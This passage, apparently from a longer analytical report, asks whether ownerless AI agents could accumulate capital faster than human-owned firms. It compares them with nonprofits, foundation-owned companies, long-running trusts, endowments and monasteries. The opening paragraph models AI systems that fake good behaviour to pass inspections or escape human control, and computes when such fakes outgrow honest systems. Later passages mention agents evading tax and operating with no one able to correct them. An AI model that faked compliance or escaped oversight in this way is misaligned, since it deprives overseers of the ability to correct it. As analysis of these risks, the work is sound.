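Punishing systems that serve themselves is difficult because some may learn to fake good behaviour. Suppose that genuine service reduces a system's growth by 10 per cent, faking it by 15 per cent and escaping human control by 20 per cent, and that inspectors misjudge one system in ten. Genuine service then grows fastest only if a system that fails inspection loses between about 12 and 56 per cent of its copies. Systems that ignore people grow faster if the penalty is lighter. Above that range, mistaken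 inspections slow honest systems so much that fakes, which always pass, outgrow them.

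## Companies and nonprofits that have no owners to pay

The third premise is that ownerless agents earn as good a return on their capital as human-owned agents and can raise outside capital equally well. Among existing businesses, nonprofits and foundation-owned companies are the closest to ownerless agents, because no shareholder can claim all of their profits. They have competed with ordinary companies for more than a century, in industries as different as hospitals and beer.

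### Why a nonprofit can't sell shares

A nonprofit can make a profit. A charitable hospital can charge more than its costs and pay its executives well, but the law forbids it to distribute the surplus to the people who control it. Lawyers call this the nondistribution constraint. The hospital has to keep the surplus or use it for its stated purpose.

The rule also prevents a nonprofit from raising money by selling shares, because investors buy shares to get a claim on future profits and a nonprofit can't give them one. It has to wait for its own surplus, borrow, or ask for donations. Henry Hansmann (1980) argued in *The Rationale for Exempting Nonprofit Organizations from Corporate Income Taxation* that the tax exemption is best understood as compensation for this difficulty. At the current American federal rate of 21 per cent, a company keeps $79 of a $100 profit and an exempt nonprofit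 keeps all $100. An ownerless agent would have the same trouble raising capital but no exemption, so it would pay the tax unless it evaded it.

Nonprofits may have an advantage with customers. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *A New Theory of Purposeful Enterprise* (2025) summarises another of Hansmann's ideas, that people buying something they can't easily judge, such as a college education, may prefer a seller that isn't trying to profit from them. The post objects that most dental practices are for-profit, although patients can hardly judge dentistry. An ownerless agent probably wouldn't earn that trust, because no law would hold it to a charitable purpose and it might want money for growth as much as a shareholder wants a dividend.

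### Raising money before making a profit

Suppose a human-owned company and an ownerless agent each have $100,000 and can earn 30 per cent a year on any amount they invest. The agent reinvests everything. The company pays half its profit to its owners, who spend it, so its capital grows by only 15 per cent a year. But the company starts by selling $900,000 of new shares, which gives it $1 million to invest. The agent takes nine years to reach $1 million, and by then the company has $3.5 million.

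A single share sale gives the company a head start but doesn't change its growth rate, so the agent overtakes it after about 19 years. To stay ahead permanently, the company would have to sell new shares worth 15 per cent of its capital every year. But a head start can be enough if the market is small. If there is room for only $3 million of capital, for example, the company fills the market in eight years, when the agent has about $800,000.

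Selling shares makes the company larger but doesn't necessarily make people as a group richer, since the $900,000 already belonged to people. If that money was earning 10 per cent elsewhere, moving it into the company, where it earns 30 per cent, raises the income on it from $90,000 to $270,000 a year. Share sales help people keep up with ownerless agents by moving people's savings to wherever the savings earn most.

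Access to shareholders matters less in businesses that need little capital. The freelance agent described earlier, for example, was short of clients rather than capital. Such access is worth much more to a business that has to build a data centre or test a drug before it can sell anything.

### Hospitals and trapped capital

For-profit and nonprofit hospitals operate side by side in the United States, which makes them easier to compare than most businesses. *Does the Profit Motive Make Jack Nimble?* (Chakravarty, Gaynor and colleagues, 2006) models the two kinds of hospital as having different aims and different costs of capital, and predicts that for-profit hospitals will be quicker both to enter a market and to leave it.

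In a 2003 paper on "trapped capital", Hansmann and the economists Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan compared how hospitals with different owners adjusted their capacity when demand fell because Americans were spending less time in hospital. For-profit hospitals responded most, followed by public hospitals and religious nonprofits, with secular nonprofits responding least. Nobody could take the money out of a half-empty secular nonprofit hospital and invest it somewhere better, and its board had no financial reason to try.

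Keeping a hospital open may still be good for its patients, so being slow to close it isn't proof of bad management, but it does reduce growth. If half of an organisation's capital earns 10 per cent a year and the other half is in empty wards earning nothing, its capital can grow by only 5 per cent a year, even if it retains all its earnings.

Some nonprofit hospitals have become for-profit, partly because of heavy debts and the prospect of cheaper capital. This suggests that the lack of share capital holds nonprofits back.

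An AI agent that rents its computers by the hour could leave a declining business much faster than a hospital can. Its capital would be stuck in a declining business only if its goal tied it to one line of work, for example if its maker told it to run a particular website forever.

### Companies that belong to foundations

Foundations own all or part of several of Europe's largest companies, including Bosch, Carlsberg and IKEA, usually because the founder or the founder's family donated the shares. These companies only partly resemble AI agents with no human beneficiaries, because people or charities eventually receive some of the money.

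Companies with no human owners can keep much of what they earn. Ingka, which runs most IKEA stores, keeps 85 per cent of its net income and pays the other 15 per cent to the foundation that owns it.

They can also sell shares if the foundation accepts outside shareholders. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has about three-quarters of the votes in the drug company Novo Nordisk but a little over a quarter of the shares. The Carlsberg Foundation's charter required it to own a majority of the brewer's shares until 2007, when the foundation changed the rule to require only a majority of the votes. The next year, Carlsberg raised about 30 billion Danish kroner from shareholders to help buy parts of a rival, Scottish & Newcastle. An ownerless agent couldn't raise money this way and remain ownerless.

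*Foundation ownership and firm growth* (Block and Fathollahi, 2022) compared 204 foundation-owned firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland with 204 other firms of similar size in the same industries. Between 2010 and 2019, the foundation-owned firms' sales grew by an average of 3.9 per cent a year and the other firms' by 7.2 per cent. The gap was 2.3 percentage points after adjusting for differences such as age, debt and profitability. With a gap that size, the other firms' sales would double relative to those of the foundation-owned firms in a little over 30 years. The two groups were about equally profitable.

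The gap between typical firms was smaller than the average gap. It was 1 percentage point at the median, 4 points among fast growers (the 90th percentile), and not significant among slow growers.

Schröder and Thomsen (2025), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, found better results among listed companies worldwide. They studied 296 companies from 2001 to 2020, some controlled by foundations and the rest by families or investors. Foundation-controlled companies earned 12.1 per cent on their assets before interest, tax and depreciation, compared with 10 per cent for the others, and their sales grew about as fast. They also had higher stock market valuations, especially in health care, where customers find quality hard to judge. Foundations that own companies, including Carlsberg's and Novo Nordisk's, helped fund the research.

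These results are evidence against the idea that a business needs profit-seeking owners to be well run. They are much weaker evidence about growth through retained profits, because all the companies had outside shareholders, and the foundation-controlled ones paid out almost 9 percentage points more of their profits as dividends than the others did.

Founders may also be more likely to give a foundation a company that is already successful. Schröder and Thomsen reply that the foundations had held their stakes for an average of 44 years, far longer than any founder could predict, and that companies with older foundations performed better. But companies that failed before 2001 couldn't appear in the sample, and their absence would also make the older foundations look good.

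### Shortage of capital or caution

The slow growth that Block and Fathollahi found could have two causes. *Performance Drivers in Foundation Owned Firms II* (2023) suggests that foundation-owned firms may be short of capital if they can't sell shares to the public, and only about 9 per cent of the firms in the German, Austrian and Swiss sample were listed. Block and Fathollahi themselves blame caution. A foundation usually has a legal duty to preserve its assets, most of which are invested in a single company, so it avoids risky expansion.

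The firms' debt levels support the second explanation. Foundation-owned firms financed 53 per cent of their assets with debt, compared with 64 per cent for the other firms. A firm short of capital would presumably have borrowed more. Schröder and Thomsen also found that unlisted foundation-owned firms invested more than comparable listed ones and earned about 3.4 percentage points more on their assets. But the two explanations overlap, because a firm that can't sell shares in a crisis has good reason to keep its debts low.

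Caution may help firms last. According to *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018), Danish firms owned by foundations have a 30 per cent chance of surviving beyond 40 years, compared with 10 per cent for other Danish firms. On average, about 3 per cent of foundation-owned firms therefore disappear each year, compared with 5.6 per cent of the others. If every firm that disappeared lost all its capital, the better survival rate would be equivalent to about 2.8 percentage points of extra growth a year, slightly more than the 2.3 points in Block and Fathollahi's study.

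The true benefit is smaller, because firms that merge also count as having disappeared, even though their owners are usually paid money they can reinvest. When Thomsen and colleagues compared foundation-owned firms with only family firms, they found no significant difference in the risk of disappearing.

An ownerless agent wouldn't have a foundation's legal duty to be careful, so it might take more risks and grow faster, but those risks would reduce the survival advantage. To grow faster and keep the full advantage, it would need large reserves, which would probably earn less than the rest of its capital.

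### Too much cash

A business that pays nothing out may eventually have more money than it can invest well. Michael Jensen, an American economist, argued in 1986 that managers in this position tend to invest badly. He used the term *free cash flow* for the cash left after a company has paid for every project that is worth its cost. Managers often prefer to spend this cash on expanding the company, since a larger company gives them more power. Jensen's best-known example was the oil industry, which grew rich when prices rose in the 1970s. Oil companies kept drilling even where returns were poor, and Mobil bought the owner of a chain of department stores.

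Suppose a business has $100 to invest, but can put only $40 into projects that earn 20 per cent a year. Anything else it tries earns 2 per cent. If it invests the whole $100 itself, it earns $9.20 a year. If it pays out $60 and the shareholders invest that in other companies at 10 per cent, the total is $14. The shareholders could spend $48 of the $60 and the total would still be $9.20.

Foundation-controlled companies ought to be prone to this problem, because nobody with a personal stake in the profits controls them. Schröder and Thomsen tested this by looking at share prices over the 11 days around acquisition announcements. The buyer's shares beat the market by 1.4 per cent on average if a foundation controlled the company, and by 0.7 per cent if not. They suggest that foundations make only clearly worthwhile deals, because paying in shares weakens their control and paying in cash uses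 up their reserves.

Their data on cash are closer to what Jensen predicted. Foundation-controlled companies with almost no cash were about 5 percentage points more profitable than similar companies. This advantage shrank as cash increased, and the estimates imply that it would disappear once cash reached about 23 per cent of a company's assets. The statistical evidence for the decline is fairly weak.

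A larger test comes from China, where the state took no dividends from its companies from 1994 to 2007, so they could reinvest all their after-tax profits. Economists at the World Bank warned in 2005 that this reinvestment escaped the scrutiny outside investors would have given it. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Zheng Song later found, in data on individual industrial firms from 1998 to 2007, that state-owned firms produced significantly less per unit of capital than private firms. Jensen's theory predicts this, but state-owned firms' overall productivity grew faster than private firms' over the same period.

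State firms retained all their profits but did not outgrow the private sector. Their share of industrial output fell from about half in 1998 to about 30 per cent in 2007. But the government was closing or selling many small state firms, so the fall doesn't show how fast the remaining ones grew. State firms could also borrow cheaply from state banks, which may also help explain why they wasted capital. The state began to collect dividends again in 2007, but most companies owed it only 5 or 10 per cent of their profits, so the change was too small to show much about the effect of paying dividends.

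An agent whose only goal was growth would have less reason to waste money than an oil executive. If it ran out of good projects, it could invest in other businesses, provided it found a way to hold the investments. An agent with a cruder goal, such as making as many copies of itself as possible, could waste money as the oil companies did, by buying copies that never found a client.

### What an agent could use instead of shares

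The simplest substitute for money from shareholders is a loan. Suppose an agent has $100,000, earns 30 per cent a year on its capital, and borrows another $100,000 at 10 per cent. After a year it has earned $60,000 and pays a sixth of that, $10,000, in interest, so its own capital grows by 50 per cent instead of 30. Borrowing on these terms would easily make up for not being able to sell shares.

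Few lenders would offer those terms to a borrower they can't sue. Lending programs on blockchains, the shared ledgers that record cryptocurrency payments, commonly handle this by requiring collateral worth more than the loan. An agent can then raise cash without selling what it owns, but only if it is already wealthy. Other ownerless agents could lend to it and keep the interest within the group, but they could lend only what they had saved.

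An agent could also sell a share of its future income. If it sold the right to a fifth of its surplus, it would have more money immediately, but its capital would then grow by 24 per cent a year instead of 30. The buyers would be beneficiaries, just as shareholders are. So would the holders of any tokens (digital certificates that people can trade) that the agent issued with a promise of part of its revenue.

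Meme coins, by contrast, give buyers no claim on the issuer's income, so an agent that issued one could keep whatever they paid. Buyers hope to resell at a higher price, which makes such sales an unreliable source of capital.

### Who corrects a bad strategy

A foundation-owned company still has people who can replace its managers. Thomsen and colleagues found that after a year of losses, departures of top managers rose more at foundation-owned firms than at others. In October 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation pushed through a change of Novo Nordisk's board after the company lost ground in the market for weight-loss drugs. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a review of evidence from Europe and the United States, concludes that this kind of ownership is financially sustainable but depends on good governance, which "cannot be taken for granted".

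Ordinary shareholders may not be much better at correcting managers. *Agents Without Principals*, which compares nonprofits with businesses, argues that shareholders in most of the business sector lost effective control to managers long ago. But shareholders can still sell their shares, and if the price falls far enough, someone may buy the company and replace its managers.

Nobody could do this to an ownerless agent whose developer had launched it and then abandoned it. The agent could compare its results with its plans and change its methods, as the most advanced self-sovereign agents would, but it would be much less likely to notice that its goal was poor. If its developer had told it to maximise the number of websites it ran, it would count a thousand unprofitable websites as a success.

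Bankruptcy would remove some of these agents, but only slowly if they were rich. An agent with $10 million that lost $100,000 a year could operate for a century, and its capital would stay tied up like the money in a half-empty hospital. Such agents would lower the average return of ownerless agents, but they wouldn't stop a few others with better strategies from growing.

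## Foundations, university endowments and trusts that accumulate

A few people have left money in trust with instructions to reinvest nearly all the income for a century or more. These instructions are much like those of an ownerless AI agent told to reinvest everything it earns.

### Franklin's bequests to Boston and Philadelphia

Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. The cities were to lend the money at 5 per cent interest to young married tradesmen, then lend the repayments to others. Vierling (1923), in *The Franklin Trust*, reprints Franklin's forecast that each fund would reach £131,000 after 100 years. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and leave the remaining £31,000 to grow to £4,061,000 over another century.

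The Boston fund did fairly well in its first century. Vierling, who converted the £1,000 to $4,867, estimated that it had reached $383,000 by 1891. That is 4.46 per cent a year, only half a point below Franklin's 5 per cent, but it left the fund 40 per cent short of his forecast. American prices were about the same in 1891 as in 1791, so the fund's real growth was also about 4.5 per cent a year, while the American economy grew at roughly 4 per cent.

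The second century went much worse. Boston withdrew $329,300 in January 1894, as Franklin had planned, and left $102,083 to compound. The fund held $4,646,613 when the trust's term ended in 1991, according to the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts in *Franklin Foundation v. Attorney General* (1993). It had grown 4 per cent a year, but prices had risen about 16-fold, so the final balance bought about as much as $300,000 had in 1894. Real growth was about 1.1 per cent a year, while the economy grew at over 3 per cent.

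Philadelphia's fund had only $172,350 in 1907, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *What “Miracle of Compound Interest”?*, so it had grown at 3.1 per cent a year. The city gave $133,076 of this to the Franklin Institute, a science museum. The remaining $39,000 or so had grown to about $2 million by 1990, or $2.3 million according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Benjamin Franklin bankrolled 200 years of small business loans*.

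Michael Meyer, who wrote a history of the bequests, told KALW (2022) that a manager in Boston decided to concentrate on the sums due at the end of each century, while Philadelphia wanted the money to keep circulating as loans. That may explain Boston's lead in the first century. In the second, Philadelphia's remainder grew faster, at about 5 per cent a year before inflation, and Boston finished ahead only because it had started that century with more.

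The Christian Science Monitor blames the disappointing results on incompetence, defaults, incomplete records and "plain old graft". The intended borrowers also disappeared as factories replaced apprenticeships, and Boston made its last loan to a married apprentice in about 1886. In 1922 Boston's fund was held in a life insurance company's policies, and by the end three-quarters of it was in loans. If the $102,083 had earned 6 per cent a year after inflation, slightly less than the long-run return on American shares, it would have reached about $470 million by 1991.

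Other people tried to get the money early. Franklin's heirs sued in 1891, which delayed the first division of Boston's fund, according to Swett's *Guide to the Franklin Fund records*. In 1958 the state legislature voted to give the fund to a technical school built with the first payout, and in 1977 some legislators wanted to promise it to Boston University. The state's highest court stopped both plans. It ruled in 1960 that Franklin had wanted to make a gift to the city and state in 1991 as well as to help apprentices, so the trust still had a purpose.

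Franklin's own instructions cost the Boston fund more than any of these people did. If the city had kept the whole $431,000 in the fund in 1894, it would have grown at the same rate to $19.6 million by 1991. Removing 76 per cent of a fund once in 200 years reduces its final value as much as removing 0.7 per cent every year.

A single gift raised the same amount more quickly than compounding did. In 1904 the industrialist Andrew Carnegie promised to match the Boston fund, which had taken more than a century to grow to its size, and the next year he gave the city about $408,000.

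### Thellusson's will

Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797, left land with an annual value of about £5,000 and other property worth over £600,000. His will ordered the trustees to accumulate the income until every child, grandchild and great-grandchild of his alive at his death had died, and then to divide everything among certain surviving descendants. *Thellusson v Woodford*, an encyclopedia entry on the resulting case, gives an estimate that the fund would exceed £14 million.

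If the land was worth about £140,000, that forecast required growth of about 4.8 per cent a year. Adam Hirsch writes in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, that the trust ended after 63 years with only slightly more than it had at the start. If it gained a tenth, it grew by 0.15 per cent a year. British prices were about the same when the trust began and ended, while the economy grew by about 2 per cent a year.

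The family challenged the will and lost, and a second dispute over who the heirs were reached the House of Lords in 1859. In its synopsis of a book about the case, Blackwell's mentions a Chancery suit that lasted more than half a century and helped to inspire Dickens's *Bleak House*. Legal fees probably don't explain all of the lost growth. To wipe out growth of 4.8 per cent, lawyers would have had to take about £35,000 a year from the start, an enormous sum at the time. Poor management and low returns on land may well have cost the trust as much.

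### Holdeen's thousand-year trusts

Jonathan Holdeen, a New York lawyer, wanted invested funds to replace taxes. Between 1945 and 1955 he set up five trusts to pay Pennsylvania's state expenses after 500 to 1,000 years. Mises Wire's *The Future of Freedom Fund and the “Unimaginable Power”* quotes a 1996 newspaper report that he put in $2.8 million and expected quadrillions or quintillions of dollars. To reach such sums in 500 years, the trusts would have to grow by 4 to 5.5 per cent a year.

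The trusts did not quite reinvest everything. Under the first one, the trustees had to give a Unitarian church 1/500 of the income for every year that had passed, so the church would get a fifth of the income after 100 years and half after 250. At a 5 per cent return, $1 million would grow to about $39 quadrillion over 500 years with everything reinvested, but to about $220 billion with the payments to the church. The final sum would be about 180,000 times smaller, mostly because of the larger payments in later years.

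Holdeen also set up a trust for Hartwick College in New York State, due to mature in 2936. In 1961 *The New York Times* warned that the trust "could ultimately shatter the nation's financial structure" (quoted in The Dish's *The Magic Of Compound Interest*, 2011). The Unitarian church later argued in court that the Pennsylvania trusts would eventually absorb all the world's money.

Their actual growth was less alarming. By 1977 the Pennsylvania trusts held more than $20 million according to the newspaper report, though the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania, in *Trust of Holdeen* (1979), mentions an estimate of more than $12 million. If the average date of Holdeen's deposits was 1950, the trusts grew at between 5.5 and 7.6 per cent a year, or between about 2 and 4 per cent after inflation, compared with about 3.6 per cent for the American economy.

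The federal tax authorities fought the trusts for three decades and eventually lost. *Estate of Holdeen v. Commissioner* traces part of that fight through several trials and appeals. Meanwhile, the church sued in 1971 for all of the income. The Pennsylvania courts agreed that accumulating income for 500 years or more was unreasonable and against public policy, and they ruled that Holdeen's orders to do so had been void from the start. The church then began to receive about $1 million a year.

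| Fund | Period | Forecast growth per year | Actual growth | Growth after inflation | Real growth of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franklin, Boston | 1791–1891 | 5% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4% |
| Franklin, Boston | 1894–1991 | 5% | 4.0% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Franklin, Philadelphia | 1791–1907 | 5% | 3.1% | 3.1% | 4% |
| Franklin, Philadelphia | 1907–1990 | 5% | about 5% | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| Thellusson | 1797–1859 | 4.8% | about 0.2% | about 0.2% | 2% |
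| Holdeen | 1950–1977 | 4–5.5% | 5.5–7.6% | 2–4% | 3.6% |

The inflation and economic figures are approximate, but only the Boston fund in its first century clearly outgrew the economy, and by only half a percentage point. Total wealth tends to grow about as fast as the economy over long periods, so most of these funds lost share of total wealth even though they reinvested nearly everything. The sample is small and unusual, but it shows how much the third premise matters, because retaining nearly 100 per cent of earnings did not make up for poor returns.

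### Legal limits on accumulation

Thellusson's will was lawful because it satisfied the rule against perpetuities, which English judges developed to stop landowners from controlling property indefinitely after death. Dukeminier and Krier explain in *The Rise of the Perpetual Trust* that a future interest in property is valid only if it must become certain within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the interest was created. The judges reasoned that a father could sensibly judge the relatives he knew but knew nothing about those not yet born. Thellusson kept within the limit by tying the trust's length to the lives of descendants who were already alive.

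The rule could be absurdly strict. Suppose someone leaves a fund to a 70-year-old woman for life, then to her children for theirs, and then to her surviving grandchildren. The gift to the grandchildren is void because the law assumes she might have another child, who might outlive everyone else by more than 21 years.

Parliament answered Thellusson with the Accumulations Act 1800. Under the Act, the founder of a trust could order it to accumulate income for only one of four periods, such as the founder's lifetime or the 21 years after the founder's death. At 5 per cent a year, a trust that reinvests all its income grows less than threefold in 21 years.

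England largely dropped this limit in the Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009. A new private trust can now accumulate for up to 125 years, in which time money would grow about 445-fold at 5 per cent a year. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had recommended that period because it was probably the longest that lawyers could already obtain by tying a trust to the lives of royal descendants. Because a charitable trust can last for ever and might otherwise never help anyone, charities are still limited to accumulating for 21 years or the founder's lifetime, unless a court or the Charity Commission allows longer.

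American courts have generally asked whether a charity's accumulation is reasonable. The Pennsylvania court struck down a 400-year plan in 1964, before it considered Holdeen's plan. The main limit on private trusts was the rule against perpetuities, which the states have been abandoning. Many first replaced it with a 90-year period. Florida later chose 360 years, and by 2003 at least 17 American jurisdictions had abolished the rule for perpetual or nearly perpetual trusts. Hirsch writes that most states have now abolished the rule or weakened it so much that trusts can last almost indefinitely.

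Dukeminier and Krier trace this change mainly to a federal tax on transfers that skip a generation. The tax exempts a fixed amount per donor, $15 million in 2026, and money put in a trust under the exemption can avoid tax on transfers between generations for as long as the trust lasts. Avoiding a 40 per cent estate tax every 30 years adds about 1.7 percentage points of growth a year. Delaware repealed the rule for everything except land in 1995, and other states followed to attract rich people's trust business (Lam 2019, *The Invisible Hand from the Grave*).

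Lam, a philosopher, worries that compounding in these "dynasty trusts" will put more and more wealth under the control of the dead. The legal historian Lawrence Friedman, whose essay Hirsch reviews, thinks the dead will not keep that control, because lawsuits deplete capital and courts let trustees change outdated terms. It is too early to tell who is right because the trusts Lam describes are only about 30 years old. Sitkoff (2004), in *The Lurking Rule Against Accumulations of Income*, put the perpetual trust industry at $100 billion, about 0.2 per cent of American household wealth at the time. Cronan (2023), in *And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus*, says these trusts are growing rapidly and are "vastly underreported".

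Sitkoff warned that perpetual trusts might still be subject to the old rule on accumulating income, which not every state had repealed along with the rule against perpetuities. Most dynasty trusts also have living heirs who want some of the money. But in some states, a founder who wants a family's capital to grow as fast as an ownerless agent's can now legally require the trust to reinvest all its income.

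### Foundations that have to spend

Before 1969, an American charitable foundation could postpone most of its giving for years, subject only to a vague ban on unreasonable accumulation, while its donors got their tax deductions immediately. Congress responded with the Tax Reform Act of 1969, which required private foundations to distribute their net income or a minimum percentage of their assets, whichever was greater. The minimum began at 6 per cent for new foundations. Congress lowered it to 5 per cent in 1976 and dropped the income test in 1981. Grants and reasonable administrative costs count towards the 5 per cent, but the cost of managing investments does not.

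The new rule conflicted with some old wills. J. B. Finley, who died in 1919, had left a trust with orders to save a quarter of its income until its capital reached $3 million. Rahauser, a Pennsylvania judge, recorded that the trustee asked a court whether it should change the terms. The 1969 Act had special provisions for organisations that already existed, so Congress did not override every such order.

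A 5 per cent payout takes roughly the whole real return on a cautious portfolio. Elroy Dimson, Paul Marsh and Mike Staunton estimate that American shares have returned about 6.5 per cent a year after inflation since 1900, and government bonds under 2 per cent. A portfolio of 60 per cent shares and 40 per cent bonds would have earned around 5 per cent a year before costs. A foundation that held this portfolio and paid out the minimum would have stayed about the same size after inflation, while the economy grew about 3 per cent a year.

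The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation that Andrew Carnegie set up in 1911, has roughly kept its original value after inflation. Carnegie gave it about $135 million, worth about $4.4 billion at 2023 prices, and in 2023 it had a little over $4 billion. The American economy grew more than twentyfold over the same period. The Rockefeller Foundation received about $183 million from John D. Rockefeller, mostly by 1919, and absorbed a sister fund in 1929. The gifts and the sister fund were together worth between $5 billion and $6 billion at 2023 prices, and the foundation had about $6 billion in 2023. Both foundations have given away billions of dollars, but neither has grown faster than the rest of the economy.

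American foundations as a group have done better, mainly because people keep creating new ones. The Foundation Center, a research organisation, counted $30 billion in foundation assets in 1975 and $486 billion in 2000. Foundations' share of household wealth rose from about half a per cent to about 1 per cent over those years, and was still about 1 per cent in 2014. Their assets grew by about 6.7 per cent a year after inflation between 1975 and 2000. To grow that fast without gifts while paying out 5 per cent a year, they would have needed a real return of about 12 per cent, well above what a mix of shares and bonds earned even in that very good period.

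Some donors don't want their foundations to last. In May 2025 Bill Gates announced that the Gates Foundation, one of the world's largest, would spend about $200 billion by the end of 2045 and then close. He chose this because he wanted the money to help people sooner, not because a law required it.

### Why rich universities got richer

University endowments have no 5 per cent rule, but most universities choose to spend 4 to 5 per cent of their endowment each year, usually based on its average value over the past few years. Averaging keeps one bad year in the markets from forcing a sudden cut in salaries or scholarships.

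The best-known evidence that large endowments earn higher returns than small ones comes from Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014). Between 1980 and 2010, the endowments of Harvard, Yale and Princeton earned an average of 10.2 per cent a year after inflation and management costs, while American endowments below $100 million earned 6.2 per cent. If nothing were spent, a dollar would grow over 30 years to about $18 at the higher rate and about $6 at the lower.

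Piketty attributed the gap to economies of scale. Harvard was spending almost $100 million a year, only about 0.3 per cent of its endowment, on managers who could find unusual investments around the world. A college with a $50 million endowment would have had to spend twice that endowment each year to hire the same team.

The gap in returns matters more once spending is included. If both kinds of university spent 5 per cent of their endowment each year, the rich universities' endowments would have grown about fourfold over the 30 years and the small ones' by only about 30 per cent, because the rich universities earned more.

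Later evidence casts doubt on whether this advantage is permanent. Sandeep Dahiya and David Yermack studied tax filings from more than 28,000 American nonprofits for the years after 2009. They found that endowments of every size did worse than simple market benchmarks and that, after adjusting for risk, larger endowments fell further short than smaller ones. An annual survey by the university finance officers' association NACUBO and the investment firm Commonfund found that endowments under $50 million earned 13 per cent in the year to June 2024, while those over $5 billion earned 9.1 per cent. Small endowments keep more of their money in ordinary shares, which did very well over the decade. The years Piketty studied may have been unusually good for the private investments that large endowments prefer.

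At the richest universities, new gifts can contribute less to growth than reinvested returns do. Harvard's endowment started the year to June 2024 at $50.7 billion, earned 9.6 per cent, paid the university $2.4 billion and received $368 million in new gifts. It ended the year at $53.2 billion. After 3 per cent inflation, it had grown by about 1.9 per cent, with gifts contributing 0.7 percentage points and reinvested returns 1.2. But Harvard has so much capital partly because donors have been adding to it since the seventeenth century, and the returns on those old gifts now count as reinvestment.

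Universities' costs also tend to rise faster than inflation. *Charitable Endowments* (1997) quotes a fundraiser who complained in 1923 that high costs were making college endowments "of less and less value". An endowment that grows by 1 per cent a year after inflation may therefore cover a shrinking share of its university's work, which gives the university a reason to spend more of the endowment.

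In 2025 Congress raised the tax on the investment income of rich private universities. Starting in 2026, the rate rises from 1.4 per cent to 4 per cent for universities with between $750,000 and $2 million of endowment per student, and to 8 per cent for those with more. Universities with fewer than 3,000 tuition-paying students are exempt. The tax will slow the growth of the richest endowments, but far less than ordinary spending will. If an endowment earns 8 per cent a year and all of it is taxable, the top rate takes 0.64 per cent of its capital a year, about an eighth of the amount spent by a university that spends 5 per cent of its endowment.

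### Which of these losses an AI agent would escape

An ownerless agent would avoid the largest of these losses, the roughly 5 per cent that foundations and universities spend each year. If it earned the same return as a foundation that paid out 5 per cent a year, the ratio of its wealth to the foundation's would double about every 14 years.

It would also avoid trustees' fees, though it would pay for its own computing. Over two centuries, a fee of 1 per cent a year reduces a fund's final value by 87 per cent. A wealthy agent could spend a tiny share of its capital on choosing investments, as Harvard did, but an agent with a few thousand dollars might spend more on its language model than a trustee would charge.

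An agent would find it harder to avoid bad investments. Franklin's fund suffered because he had specified a kind of borrower who later disappeared, and an agent with a fixed goal could have the same trouble. Even a flexible agent might be unable to buy the kind of shares that would have made Boston's fund rich, because it couldn't legally own them.

The courts both helped and hurt the trusts. Holdeen's plan failed because a church had a right to some of the income and sued for the rest. An ownerless agent would have no beneficiary who could sue it for accumulating too much. The laws on perpetuities and accumulation apply to trusts, so a government would need other legal grounds to stop the agent. But Franklin's fund lasted until 1991 because a court prevented the legislature from spending it early. An agent without legal title would have no such protection from anyone who obtained its key.

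Taxes would probably cost an ownerless agent more than they cost Holdeen's trusts, whose charitable status survived the tax authorities' challenge.

People could also use AI to make their own trusts behave more like ownerless agents. Catanzaro (2024) warns in *Algorithmic Dead Hands* that AI systems could let people control their property and heirs after death, and argues for keeping strict limits on perpetuities. An AI trustee that followed its founder's orders exactly would keep saving and would make no exceptions out of sympathy for an heir. In a state that allowed perpetual accumulation, such a trust could reinvest as much as an ownerless agent, apart from tax. It could also own shares, sue thieves and borrow from a bank.

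## How monasteries and other religious houses grew rich, and why they stopped

Some monasteries lasted a thousand years, compared with two centuries for Franklin's trusts, and monasteries had several features that would help an ownerless agent accumulate wealth. A monastery didn't die, and it had no heirs to divide its property. Its monks owned nothing themselves and promised to live simply. Its land was also hard to lose. Hicklin, Patzold and colleagues (2025) explain in *Property* that from late antiquity people could give a church as much as they liked, even if their heirs objected. The church could then exchange the land for something of equal value but never sell it or give it away, and anyone who took land from a church was called a "murderer of the poor".

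Monasteries nevertheless had many beneficiaries. The English monasteries that Henry VIII closed spent about half their income on food and drink, according to Peyton's thesis *God and Mammon* (2025). The monks of Durham averaged a pint of wine and a gallon of ale a day. Alms took somewhere between 2.5 and 7 per cent of income. Monasteries also sold corrodies, which were allowances of food and drink that people often bought as security for old age. They employed about three servants for every monk or nun. Patrons expected hospitality and prayers, and popes collected taxes. Some abbots took far more than their monks. In 1275 the abbot of St Gallen, in what is now Switzerland, took 900 of the abbey's 1,042 marks of revenue.

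English monasteries had a gross income of about £162,000 a year in 1535. That was £13 for each of the 12,000 or so monks and nuns, but only a little over £3 a head counting servants. After food and drink, a monastery had at most half its income left, and it still had to pay the servants and repair the roof. It could therefore reinvest a far smaller share of its income than an accumulating trust.

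### The Church's share of the land

Churches owned very little land in the early fourth century. Wood (2022), in *The Christian Economy of the Early Medieval West*, suggests that by 700 they held up to a third of Western Europe's farmland, but admits that any such figure is a guess. The evidence comes mostly from wills, charters and estate surveys. In 616 Bishop Bertram of Le Mans left the Church perhaps 300,000 hectares, about half a per cent of modern France. By the early ninth century the abbey of Saint-Germain-des-Prés in Paris owned almost 1 per cent.

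The historian David Herlihy used a different method in 1961. Medieval charters often identify a piece of land by naming the owners of neighbouring land, so he counted how often the neighbour was a church. He thought that churches' share of the land reached a third only in the ninth century, when the Church in Italy held twice as much as in the eighth. In eleventh-century charters, churches were about a fifth of the neighbours in Italy and almost 40 per cent in northern France. The method may overstate their share, because most surviving charters come from church archives and churches liked to acquire land next to their own.

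England has better figures because two kings ordered surveys. William the Conqueror's Domesday Book covers most of the country in 1086, and Domesday Book Online's *Life in the 11th Century* puts the share of bishops and abbots at 26 per cent. According to Catholic Online, the Church already held 25 per cent of the country's tax assessment in 1066, before the Norman Conquest. Henry VIII's survey of 1535, the *Valor Ecclesiasticus*, recorded the income of every church institution. Peyton puts the monasteries' share of the land at that time at between a twentieth and a sixth, not counting the land owned by bishops, cathedrals and parish churches.

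| Place and date | Share of land | Owners included |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe, about 700 | up to a third | all churches |
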